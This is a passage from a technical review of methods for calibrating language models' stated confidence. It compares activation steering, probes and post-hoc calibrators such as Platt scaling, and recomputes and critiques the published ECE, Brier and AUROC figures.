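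Although α also appears stable, the same strength lowers confidence by very different amounts on different datasets. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level before steering, its ECE scores imply that α = 0.6 lowered average confidence by 42 to 60 points on NQOpen but only 8 to 26 points on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues search separately for each model and dataset, and they compute each vector from the questions that the search selects. Part of the adjustment may therefore happen when they compute the vector. If someone used the NQOpen vector on a mixture of NQOpen and MMLU questions, it might not lower confidence by the right amount on either.

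### How much of the gain is a lower average

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals the average gap g. The formula for a uniform shift then implies that the best such shift would lower its Brier score from B to B − ECE². The table compares that score with the best steered score. The third and last columns are calculated here from Zhao and colleagues' scores.

| Model and dataset | Brier before | Brier, best uniform shift | Brier, best steering | Accuracy range in which steering beats a constant |
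|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.495 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 20.2–79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.453 | 0.196 | 0.199 | 27.4–72.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.265 | 0.236 | 0.242 | 41.1–58.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.485 | 0.181 | 0.159 | 19.8–80.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.310 | 0.231 | 0.263 | none |

For Llama, steering and a uniform shift give nearly the same score on all three datasets. On PopQA, steering lowered the Brier score by 0.334, and the shift alone would have lowered it by 0.325. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the components produce high confidence by default, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Reducing that default would lower confidence on both right and wrong answers.

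Qwen doesn't fit this pattern. On MMLU, steering did clearly worse than a shift. On NQOpen it did better, by 0.022, so it must have changed how confidence varied between questions as well as the average. It may have lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. But moving all the stated confidences closer together would also improve the Brier score, because differences in confidence that have little to do with correctness add to the squared error. This would not change their order, so the Brier score alone can't show that the ranking improved.

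A stricter baseline is a model that states its own accuracy, p, as its confidence on every question. Its Brier score is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcomes. If a steered model scores close to this, the user would have done about as well with a single confidence value for the whole dataset.

Qwen answers 20.8% of NQOpen questions correctly, so always stating 20.8% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.208 × 0.792 = 0.165. Steering reached 0.159, only 0.006 better. The steered confidence contains more information than that difference suggests. With an ECE of 0.103, the squared calibration error must be at least 0.103², or about 0.011, so the resolution must be at least about 0.017 to give a total of 0.159. The remaining calibration errors cancel most of the gain from resolution, so better calibration could have made the advantage over a constant somewhat larger.

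On MMLU, the same calculation puts Qwen's accuracy at 62.5%, so stating 62.5% on every question would score 0.234. The steered model's score of 0.263 is worse than that, and worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%, which requires no knowledge of the model's accuracy. If Qwen was underconfident at some levels before steering, its true accuracy would be higher than these estimates. That would lower the score for a constant answer on MMLU and raise it on NQOpen, so neither comparison would reverse.

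The last column of the table gives the corresponding thresholds for Llama. On PopQA, steering beats the constant only if the model answered more than 20.2% of the questions correctly. At 21% accuracy, the constant would score 0.166 and steering would have almost no advantage. At 25%, the constant would score 0.188 and steering would have a useful advantage. An ECE of 0.020 is compatible with both cases. On MMLU, steering beats the constant only if accuracy was between about 41% and 59%, and even at 50% its advantage would be only 0.008.

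Steering greatly improves calibration over the original model. But compared with using a single well-chosen number, steering is only slightly better for Qwen on NQOpen and is worse for Qwen on MMLU. It still helps users who would otherwise see only the unsteered numbers, which are far more misleading.

### Choosing the strength on the evaluation data

Zhao and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores on each full dataset, including the confident errors they used to find the components and build the vectors. The best steering strengths also come from a sweep over the same questions. The results are therefore not held-out estimates of how well steering would work on new questions.

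Random error probably accounts for little of the gain. For Qwen on NQOpen, the smallest of the three datasets, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Choosing the best-scoring of a few strengths might improve ECE by around 0.01 through chance alone, whereas steering improved it by 0.448. A strength chosen on one dataset also works reasonably well on the others, although each dataset would still have its own components and vectors. For Llama, a strength of 0.6, chosen on PopQA, would give an ECE of 0.088 on NQOpen, equal to the best value there, and 0.087 on MMLU, where the best is 0.074.

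A harder test would apply the same components, vectors and strength to new questions that the model answers more or less accurately, because a strength that suits one level of accuracy can leave the model badly miscalibrated at another.

Zhao and colleagues write that they want to show that the components cause inflated confidence, not to outperform existing calibration methods. They treat the fall in ECE across the full dataset as further evidence of this causal role. Reusing the discovery questions matters less for that purpose. The experiments show that editing ten components can change a model's stated confidence by tens of points.

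The fall in ECE is weaker evidence that these components cause overconfidence in particular, since anything that lowers a very overconfident model's confidence will bring that confidence closer to the model's accuracy. A more specific test would compare how much steering lowers confidence on right and wrong answers. If the components inflate confidence mainly when the model is wrong, steering should lower confidence more on wrong answers, and AUROC should rise.

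## Does adjusting the steering to each question work better?

Adaptive steering applies a different amount of steering to each question, or none to some questions. Unlike fixed steering, it can lower confidence where the model is too sure and raise it where the model is too hesitant. Miao and Ungar report that this approach greatly reduced ECE on mathematics problems. Judging by their scores, though, adjusting the strength to each question seems to have helped one of their three models a great deal and another hardly at all.

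### Setting a target for each question

Miao and Ungar start with their accuracy probe, which uses the model's activations to predict how often the model will get a question right. Because the raw predictions may be systematically too high or too low, Miao and Ungar correct them with isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with the accuracy observed at that level, while ensuring that a higher prediction never gets a lower value. Suppose that three equal groups of questions have predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but accuracies of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. The third group has a higher prediction than the second but a lower accuracy, so isotonic regression averages their accuracies and assigns 0.40 to both. The corrected prediction becomes the question's target confidence.

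The next step is to find a steering strength that should produce that target. Miao and Ungar steer the validation questions at each of their 41 strengths and record the mean stated confidence. They then join the points with a smooth curve that never reverses direction, and read it backwards. If m(α) is the mean confidence at strength α and c is the question's target, the strength is

α = m⁻¹(c)

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, published at wider intervals, illustrate the calculation.

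| α | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 18.2% | 29.3% | 37.4% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 71.4% | 85.8% |

A target of 33% lies between the values at −0.50 and −0.25. Drawing a straight line between them gives

α = −0.50 + 0.25 · (33 − 29.3) / (37.4 − 29.3) ≈ −0.39

The same calculation for a target of 80% gives about +0.65, so the two questions get pushes in opposite directions.

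Finally, the model rates its confidence 50 times at the chosen strength, and the average is the final estimate. A single rating would be noisier. The model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run, so the method changes its stated confidence but not its answer.

The curve describes an average question, so a single question may end up far from its target. Suppose two questions both have a target of 33%, but the unsteered model's stated confidence is 70% on one and 20% on the other. Both get a steering strength of −0.39, which lowers average confidence by about 12 points. If each question moves by that amount, they end up at 58% and 8%. Differences in the original confidence that have nothing to do with accuracy therefore remain after steering. Fitting separate curves for questions that start with high and low confidence might remove some of these differences.

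Some curves also make it hard to find the steering strength that gives a target confidence. Mistral 7B's mean confidence on MATH is 64.7% at both α = 0 and α = +0.25, so a target near 65% doesn't identify a single strength. Between α = −0.75 and α = −0.50, its mean confidence rises from 23.1% to 51.4%, so a small error in strength has a large effect there. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B's mean confidence only moves from 62.2% to 77.0% over the whole range from −0.75 to +0.75. Reaching a target of 30% would take much stronger steering, if that is possible at all.

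### How much the adjustment adds

Miao and Ungar tested the full method on MATH with three base models. The table gives ECE and the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on individual questions. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction | Mean absolute error, unsteered | Mean absolute error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
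| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The paper reports that ECE fell by a factor of 4 to 7, but the factors in its results range from 3.4 to 10.6. Confidence on a typical question is still off by about 10 points after steering. ECE is lower than that because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For Llama, ECE fell by a factor of four, while the average error on a question only halved.

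Their Brier scores are 0.024 for Llama, 0.021 for Mistral and 0.035 for Qwen. They compare stated confidence with the share of 50 attempts that were right, rather than with the outcome of one attempt, which lowers the scores by leaving out the variation between attempts. If a model gets a question right half the time, stating 50% scores 0 on their measure and 0.25 on the usual one. This means their scores can't be compared with those of Zhao and colleagues or with ConfidenceBench.

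Miao and Ungar argue that no single steering strength can calibrate every question, but their results table doesn't include fixed steering. The formula for a uniform shift gives an idea of what fixed steering might have achieved, because the formula also holds when accuracies replace single outcomes. The best Brier score a uniform shift could reach is the original score minus the squared ECE. The shift would do less well if the model were overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

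| Model | Brier, unsteered | Brier, uniform shift at best | Brier, adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

For Llama, adaptive steering did far better than any uniform shift could have. Its average confidence was not very far off, and most of its error came from differences between questions, which only per-question adjustment can fix. For Qwen, a uniform shift might have achieved almost all of the improvement. Mistral falls in between, although its unsteered figures are slightly inconsistent. A mean absolute error of 40.0 points implies a Brier score of at least 0.160, because the mean of the squared errors is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. The reported score is 0.159, so Miao and Ungar may have calculated the two measures on differently grouped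 data.

### Acting only on likely errors

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method called probe-conditioned head intervention, which uses a probe to determine whether to intervene at all. The model solves a mathematics problem and then fills in a yes-or-no field for whether it is confident. The method can change this coarse statement of confidence but not the answer, which is already fixed.

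Six tokens of standard text separate the answer from the yes or no. At one or more of these tokens, a probe in a middle layer estimates the probability s that a confident answer is wrong. Li and colleagues trained the probe to tell wrong answers marked "yes" from right answers marked "yes". If s is below 0.5, the model runs as normal. Otherwise, the method rescales the output z of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, in the next four layers:

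z′ = (1 + (g − 1) · s) · z

Each head has its own learned number g. A head's output never changes if g = 1, and it falls by 80% if g = 0 and s = 0.8. Training sets the values of g to push wrong answers from "yes" towards "no". It also penalises any values that cut a right answer's preference for "yes" below 70% of its original size. This method scales existing outputs instead of adding a fixed direction, so strictly speaking it isn't a steering vector.

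Li and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems and tested on 5,000 others. The last two columns show the shares of answers originally marked "yes" that the method changed to "no".

| Model and tokens edited | ECE (points) | AUROC | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | 21.9 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, last token | 11.7 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, first five tokens | 9.2 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
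| Gemma 3 4B, none | 26.3 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 16.9 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, first five tokens | 23.6 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The rise in Qwen's AUROC is the most important result. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, so this method must be adding information from the probe about which answers are right.

The abstract pairs an 82.2% correction rate, which comes from editing the last token, with a 5.1% damage rate, which comes from editing the first five. Qwen said "yes" on 97.5% of the problems, and its ECE suggests that about 76% of its answers were right. Out of 1,000 answers with a "yes", roughly 770 would then be right and 230 wrong. Editing the last token changes the "yes" to "no" for about 189 of the wrong answers and 83 of the right ones. About 94% of the answers that keep their "yes" are right, up from 77%,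 but so are nearly a third of those changed to "no". Editing the first five tokens changes the "yes" to "no" for about 146 wrong answers and 39 right ones, and about 90% of the answers that keep their "yes" are right.

These counts may also explain why ECE stays near 12 points when Li and colleagues edit the last token. About 124 of the 1,000 answers now have the wrong label, with 83 right answers marked "no" and 41 wrong ones marked "yes". If the model puts nearly all its probability on one label for each answer, those mistakes alone produce an ECE of about 12 points. A model that could state a confidence of 70% could express doubt without rejecting the answer, but Li and colleagues have only tested the yes-or-no format.

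The method's results depend on which tokens it edits and what later layers can attend to. Editing only the third token in Qwen left ECE almost unchanged at 22.7 points, but AUROC fell to 0.382, so right answers tended to have lower confidence than wrong ones. The probe also separated right from wrong answers poorly at that token. In Gemma, editing the first five tokens corrected few errors until Li and colleagues also stopped later layers from attending to anything before the standard text other than the answer. The method then changed 40.4% of wrong answers and 6.1% of right ones. They chose the probe and editing layers using only the training problems, but they tried many combinations of tokens and attention limits on the test problems, so the best combinations may look slightly better than they would on new problems.

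Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary steering vector, computed from wrong answers marked "yes" and wrong answers marked "no". It changed only 0.1% of Qwen's confident wrong answers and 0.5% of Gemma's. This is a weak test of steering. Qwen almost never says "no", so its vector must have been computed from few examples of doubt. They also scaled the vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 8, which may be small compared with the activations. And they didn't use the probe to decide when to apply the vector, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing which answers to adjust from the benefit of rescaling attention heads.

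### Matching hedges to disagreement

Ji and colleagues adjust the wording of an answer instead of a number or a yes-or-no label. They want the model to hedge more when its answers disagree with each other. To measure disagreement, they sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and compute

semantic uncertainty = −Σ s · log s

where s is the share of samples in each group. If all ten samples name the same town, the result is 0. If six name one town, three another and one a third, it is about 0.90.

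The steering strength is the semantic uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus the verbal uncertainty that the model already expresses. For a question with a semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.2, the strength is 0.6. If the verbal uncertainty is larger, the strength is zero, so the method can add hedges but never remove unnecessary ones. The method steers only when a separate classifier, which uses both measures, predicts that the answer will be wrong.

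The table averages results over TriviaQA, NQOpen and PopQA. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
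| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident wrong answers fell in every model, by about 30% on average in relative terms, but much of the fall comes from refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points, while all wrong answers fell by 6.7. The other 3.4 points were answers that were still wrong but now hedged. Refusals account for about two thirds of the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, 37% in Qwen, and 44% in the larger Llama. The method also replaced a few correct answers with refusals.

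Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same strengths on the same flagged questions. On NQOpen, confident wrong answers fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging vector. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging vector, so random vectors produced about three quarters of the hedging vector's effect. Disturbing the model on questions it is likely to get wrong apparently helps even when the direction is random, but the choice of direction mattered much more on NQOpen than on TriviaQA. A hedging vector built from TriviaQA questions worked as well on NQOpen as one built from NQOpen questions, and nearly as well on PopQA.

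Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so they also tried predicting both kinds of uncertainty with probes, which worked less well. On PopQA, confident wrong answers fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with probes, compared with 21.6% when they measured the uncertainties directly. The average verbal uncertainty of right answers also rose to 0.39, compared with 0.20, so with probes the model often hedged on questions it answered correctly.

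Even if semantic uncertainty were measured perfectly, this method would match hedging to the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic uncertainty is zero, so the method will never add a hedge to that answer.

### Correcting the answer probabilities

CORAL applies its predictions of signed error directly to the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, call this steering, but their formula doesn't add anything to the activations. They run the model once with each answer option and average its activations over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts how much too high or too low the option's probability is. After subtracting the average correction so that the corrections sum to zero, they compute

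p′ ∝ max(p + γ · r, 0)

for each option, where p is the original probability, r is the correction and γ is the strength, and rescale the results to sum to 1. On validation questions, γ = 1 worked best.

Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and CORAL corrects these by −0.21, +0.23, −0.03 and +0.01. The new probabilities are 0.34, 0.53, 0.07 and 0.06. The second option is now the most likely, so CORAL has changed the model's answer as well as its token-probability confidence. It doesn't affect any confidence the model states in words or digits.

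On MMLU questions that Miao and colleagues had not used for training, CORAL reduced Mistral 7B's ECE from 18.5 to 3.3 points and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, CORAL raised accuracy by 13.5 points but barely changed ECE, which was already only 3.2 points.

Miao and colleagues then applied a probe trained on RACE and CommonsenseQA to four other benchmarks without retraining it. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after, followed by averages over the three models, calculated here from their scores.

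| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B | Average fall in ECE | Average rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 8.6 → 3.7 | 4.8 → 4.1 | 6.2 → 5.5 | 28% | 10.5 points |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 32.9 → 3.1 | 28.5 → 10.4 | 29.5 → 11.4 | 72% | 3.5 points |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 11.4 → 10.7 | 17.6 → 7.2 | 17.1 → 11.5 | 33% | 14.4 points |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 20.2 → 3.2 | 5.1 → 3.2 | 13.1 → 6.5 | 57% | 1.9 points |

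ECE fell in all 12 cases, by an average of 49% according to Miao and colleagues. This is much better evidence of transfer than Miao and Ungar provide for stated confidence, because they applied the vector to new datasets but never measured calibration there. The reductions ranged from 6% for Mistral on OpenBookQA to 91% for Mistral on HellaSwag. Some of the small ones may be noise. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, split into 25 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 6 points.

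They also report an average accuracy gain of 14% relative to the starting accuracy, or about 7.6 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from how they obtain the original probabilities. The model scores the text of each option separately, so a correct option may get a low probability because its wording is unusual. A probe could improve accuracy by learning to correct for wording. In that case, models that choose between lettered options might benefit less.

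### Deciding when not to steer

Steering along a probe's direction may not reduce errors, even if the probe predicts them well. MERA, the method introduced in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025), therefore includes a test that can switch steering off for a whole task. MERA is meant to correct the model's answers rather than change how confident it sounds.

A linear probe w·h predicts the model's error from the activation h, where error means one minus the probability of the right answer. If the predicted error is no higher than a threshold t, MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector that brings the prediction down to the threshold:

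v = ((t − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w

This works because applying the probe to the steered activation gives w·h + (t − w·h), which equals t. With a threshold of 0.4, a predicted error of 0.7 produces a push three times as large as a predicted error of 0.5 does, and a predicted error of 0.3 produces no push.

Bringing down the predicted error doesn't guarantee that the real error falls, so Hedström and colleagues try several thresholds on separate labelled questions. They accept a threshold only if it raises accuracy by more than

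b = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of questions, and δ is the accepted risk of a false positive. This margin protects against picking a threshold that did well by luck. With ten thresholds and δ = 0.01, accuracy has to rise by more than 12.3 points on 250 questions, or 6.2 points on 1,000. If no threshold passes, MERA doesn't steer at all on that task.

Hedström and colleagues tested this on five datasets and six small models, with two ways of extracting each answer, for 60 combinations. Accuracy improved in 24 of them, stayed the same in 34, and fell by about 1% in two. MERA worked best on detecting spam messages, where it eliminated up to 87% of the errors. On the two sets of MMLU questions, it improved accuracy in only 3 of 24 combinations. Without the threshold rule, steering at a fixed strength along the weights of a logistic classifier sometimes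 reduced accuracy to zero.

These results are about accuracy, and Hedström and colleagues don't report ECE or Brier scores. Their rule also works with other performance measures, so a researcher could apply it to confidence by turning a vector on only if it clearly lowers the Brier score. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so proving a small improvement this way would take thousands of labelled answers.

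## Does steering do better than simpler corrections?

So far, steering has not calibrated stated confidence better than applying a two-parameter formula to the number the model writes. Adaptive steering can also improve discrimination, but the extra information comes from a probe, and researchers could report the probe's estimate directly. The case for steering is stronger when a model's confidence has to change what it writes or does.

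### Correcting the number afterwards

A post-hoc calibrator is a function that turns each stated probability p into a corrected one, p′. Researchers fit it on answers that they have already marked right or wrong. Two common calibrators start from the log-odds,

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, then

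temperature scaling: p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. With T = 2, a confidence of 77% becomes 65%, but no T brings it below 50%, so the method can't correct a model that states 77% and is right 20% of the time. Platt scaling can correct this because its offset b shifts every confidence up or down. With a scale of a = 1 and b = −2.6, 77% becomes 20%.

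Two other calibrators, isotonic regression and histogram binning, have no fixed formula. Miao and Ungar use isotonic regression to correct their probe. Histogram binning replaces each stated probability with the accuracy of the answers in its bin.

Zhao and colleagues fitted all four calibrators on half of each dataset and scored them on the other half. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | Best steering | Platt | Isotonic | Temperature | Histogram |
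|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.302 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.232 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.304 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling beat steering in all four cases, even though the comparison gave steering an advantage. The steering scores come from the full datasets, and Zhao and colleagues chose the best steering strength on those same questions.

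Temperature scaling failed on the factual questions because it can't bring confidence below 50%. Qwen answers 20.8% of NQOpen correctly, so moving every confidence to 50% would leave an ECE of about 0.29, close to the 0.304 in the table. By the same reasoning, Llama's accuracy is probably about 20% on PopQA and 25% on NQOpen. At those accuracies, Llama's steered Brier scores are about the same as or worse than the score from giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence.

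The histogram binning results look wrong, because a correction fitted on about 7,000 MMLU questions should not have raised Llama's ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the increase, so steering's better results than histogram binning deserve little weight.

Platt scaling also needs few labels. With 200 marked answers and an accuracy of 20%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is under 3 percentage points. Platt scaling can give every answer the same probability by setting a = 0, so with enough data it should do at least about as well as the best constant. Steering doesn't have this safeguard, and on MMLU it left Qwen with a worse Brier score than a constant.

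Platt scaling with a positive slope a can't improve the ranking of answers, because it keeps them in the same order. Two answers that both had 95% confidence will still have equal confidence afterwards. Steering can separate such ties, which might improve discrimination. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues covers only ECE, so it can't show whether discrimination improved.

### Reporting the probe's estimate

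Miao and Ungar use a probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steer the model towards it. A simpler method would report the target without steering. Their results table compares steered confidence with token probabilities, unsteered confidence and a prompting method, but not with the probe alone.

Let c be the probe's target for a question, a the model's true accuracy on it, and e the amount by which the steered confidence misses the target. The average squared error after steering is

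E[(c + e − a)²] = E[(c − a)²] + E[e²] − 2E[e(a − c)]

The first term on the right is the error from reporting the probe's target directly. Steering does better than the probe only if the last term is larger than E[e²], so the steered confidence would have to miss the target mostly in the direction of the true accuracy. This is possible because e includes differences in the model's original confidence, which may contain information the probe lacks. But a regression on the probe's estimate and the original confidence could use the same information without steering.

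The published figures allow a rough comparison between the probe and steering. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, leaving 45% of that variance as squared error. This error would be lower than the steered model's Brier score of 0.035 if the standard deviation of accuracy across questions were below about 28 percentage points, but Miao and Ungar don't report that figure. The probe would certainly have used less compute, since it reads one activation, while their method generates 50 ratings per question.

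Other researchers report a probe's output directly. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over its answer. They then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether the answer is right from those averages and the probability that the model assigned to its whole output. They use the forest's prediction as the confidence estimate.

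They judge the estimates with a measure called EURO, which asks how useful a confidence estimate is to someone deciding which answers to accept. A number u between 0 and 1 sets the stakes. The user accepts an answer if its confidence is above u, and

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) · right answers accepted + u · wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) · all right answers + u · all wrong answers]

At u = 0.9, rejecting a wrong answer is worth nine times as much as accepting a right one. AUC-EURO is the average over all values of u. Perfect knowledge of which answers are right scores 1. A model with 50% accuracy that always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, although its ECE is zero.

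The table shows results for Qwen3 30B on APIGen, which tests whether the model writes correct calls to software tools. The calibration measure, smECE, is a version of ECE that smooths over the probability scale instead of using bins. High stakes means u is at least two thirds.

| Source of confidence | smECE | AUC-EURO | AUC-EURO, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.261 | 0.510 | 0.594 |
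| Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.788 | 0.669 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.795 | 0.688 |
| ACUTE, all layers | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.812 |
| ACUTE, best late layer | 0.063 | 0.872 | 0.822 |

Platt scaling and ACUTE are about equally well calibrated here, but ACUTE is much better at identifying which tool calls to trust. Its advantage depends on the task. Averaged over six smaller models, late-layer activations gave an AUC-EURO of 0.83 on MMLU, compared with 0.79 for the best single-number calibrator tested. On summaries of scientific papers, ACUTE was barely better than the calibrators.

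ACUTE needs little data or computing time. On tool calls with Gemma 3 12B, most versions of ACUTE did better with 25 labelled examples than two calibrators did with 1,000. For Qwen3 30B, the forest took 0.00007 seconds per answer, while the model took almost 16 seconds to write one.

This advantage may shrink on unfamiliar tasks. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes MICE, an earlier confidence estimator for tool calls. MICE decodes an answer from each layer of the model and measures how closely it resembles the final one, on the theory that an answer that forms gradually is more trustworthy than one that appears in the last layer. In tests on unfamiliar tools, which left one of 50 out of the training data at a time, MICE spread its estimates more widely than ordinary calibrators but scored about the same. Adaptive steering has the same weakness because its targets also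 come from a probe.

### Confidence in the model's own words

A program can print the probe's estimate beside the answer, or in place of the number that the model wrote, so that people who read only the model's text still see it. The case for steering is stronger when the model expresses confidence in words. The hedging vector that Ji and colleagues built can change "Bournemouth" to "maybe Bournemouth", which a probe can't do, although many of the answers the vector changed became refusals.

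A second reply is that a model may use its own confidence later, for example when deciding whether to look something up. Kumaran's experiments with Gemma 4 give this some support, because pushing activations towards low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, but they don't show that it withheld the answers that were incorrect. The reply doesn't apply to Miao and Ungar's method, which solves the problem in a separate run that the steered confidence can't influence.

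Steering that affects a model's reasoning can also make the model doubt a correct answer for a false reason. Nikas and colleagues built steering vectors for ambiguity by contrasting ambiguous sentences ("John and Anna are married") with clear versions ("John and Anna are married to each other"). They then asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model correctly answered 1935 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With an ambiguity vector added, it gave the same answer but lowered its confidence to 4, citing an invented successor who was supposedly chosen in 2011 and born in 1965.

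Researchers could also put the probe's estimate in the prompt ("you get questions like this right about 40% of the time") and let the model hedge or search accordingly. If that worked as well as steering, there would be little reason to edit activations.

### Changing the prompt

SteerConf (Zhou et al., 2025) steers confidence through prompt wording alone. It uses several prompts, ranging from cautious to confident, to get the model's stated confidence, then combines the answers into one estimate. It needs no access to activations, so it also works on models available only through an API.

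Miao and Ungar tested SteerConf on the same mathematics problems and base models as their own method. The table compares SteerConf with the models' unsteered stated confidence. ECE and mean absolute error are in percentage points.

| Model | ECE | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 46.3 | 20.2 → 53.6 | 0.084 → 0.406 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 24.3 | 40.0 → 29.1 | 0.159 → 0.201 |
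| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 → 19.5 | 36.9 → 41.4 | 0.167 → 0.259 |

SteerConf reduced ECE for Mistral and Qwen but tripled it for Llama, and it worsened the Brier score for all three models. Qwen's ECE nearly halved while its typical error on a question grew, so more of the errors must have cancelled out within bins. Adaptive steering had a much lower ECE, between 3.3 and 10.7 points.

The comparison puts SteerConf at a disadvantage in two ways. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, so asking them to be cautious may have unpredictable effects. Adaptive steering also used labelled questions to train the probe, correct its output and choose the steering strengths, while SteerConf used none. A fairer test would run both methods on chat models and apply Platt scaling to SteerConf's estimates, using the same labelled questions. It should also include Platt scaling of the unsteered confidence,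 because for Qwen a uniform shift alone might have performed almost as well as adaptive steering.

### Fine-tuning instead of steering

Nikas and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on the same questions, measuring confidence by token probability in most tests. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The usual loss for this training is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibrated probabilities as well as right answers.

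Their own method, DART, adds a penalty to that loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · (−log p) + λ · ‖change in activations outside the ambiguity directions‖²

Here λ is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer. When λ is high, training mostly discourages changes outside the ambiguity directions. DART uses the same kind of directions as steering vectors, but to guide training.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one reading. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with a correct one.

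| Method | smECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering helped a little but made the answers worse. Its AUC-EURO of 0.599 is far below the roughly 0.75 that a model of similar accuracy would get by always stating its average accuracy. Fine-tuning did much better, and almost all of its benefit came from ordinary LoRA. The ambiguity directions improved calibration further but hardly changed AUC-EURO.

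The steering had to be very strong to have even this effect. On all three datasets, validation most often chose the largest strength tested, which added a vector twice as long as the average activation. The vector's direction may not have mattered much, since ambiguity vectors beat most of 20 random directions in some tests, but not consistently.

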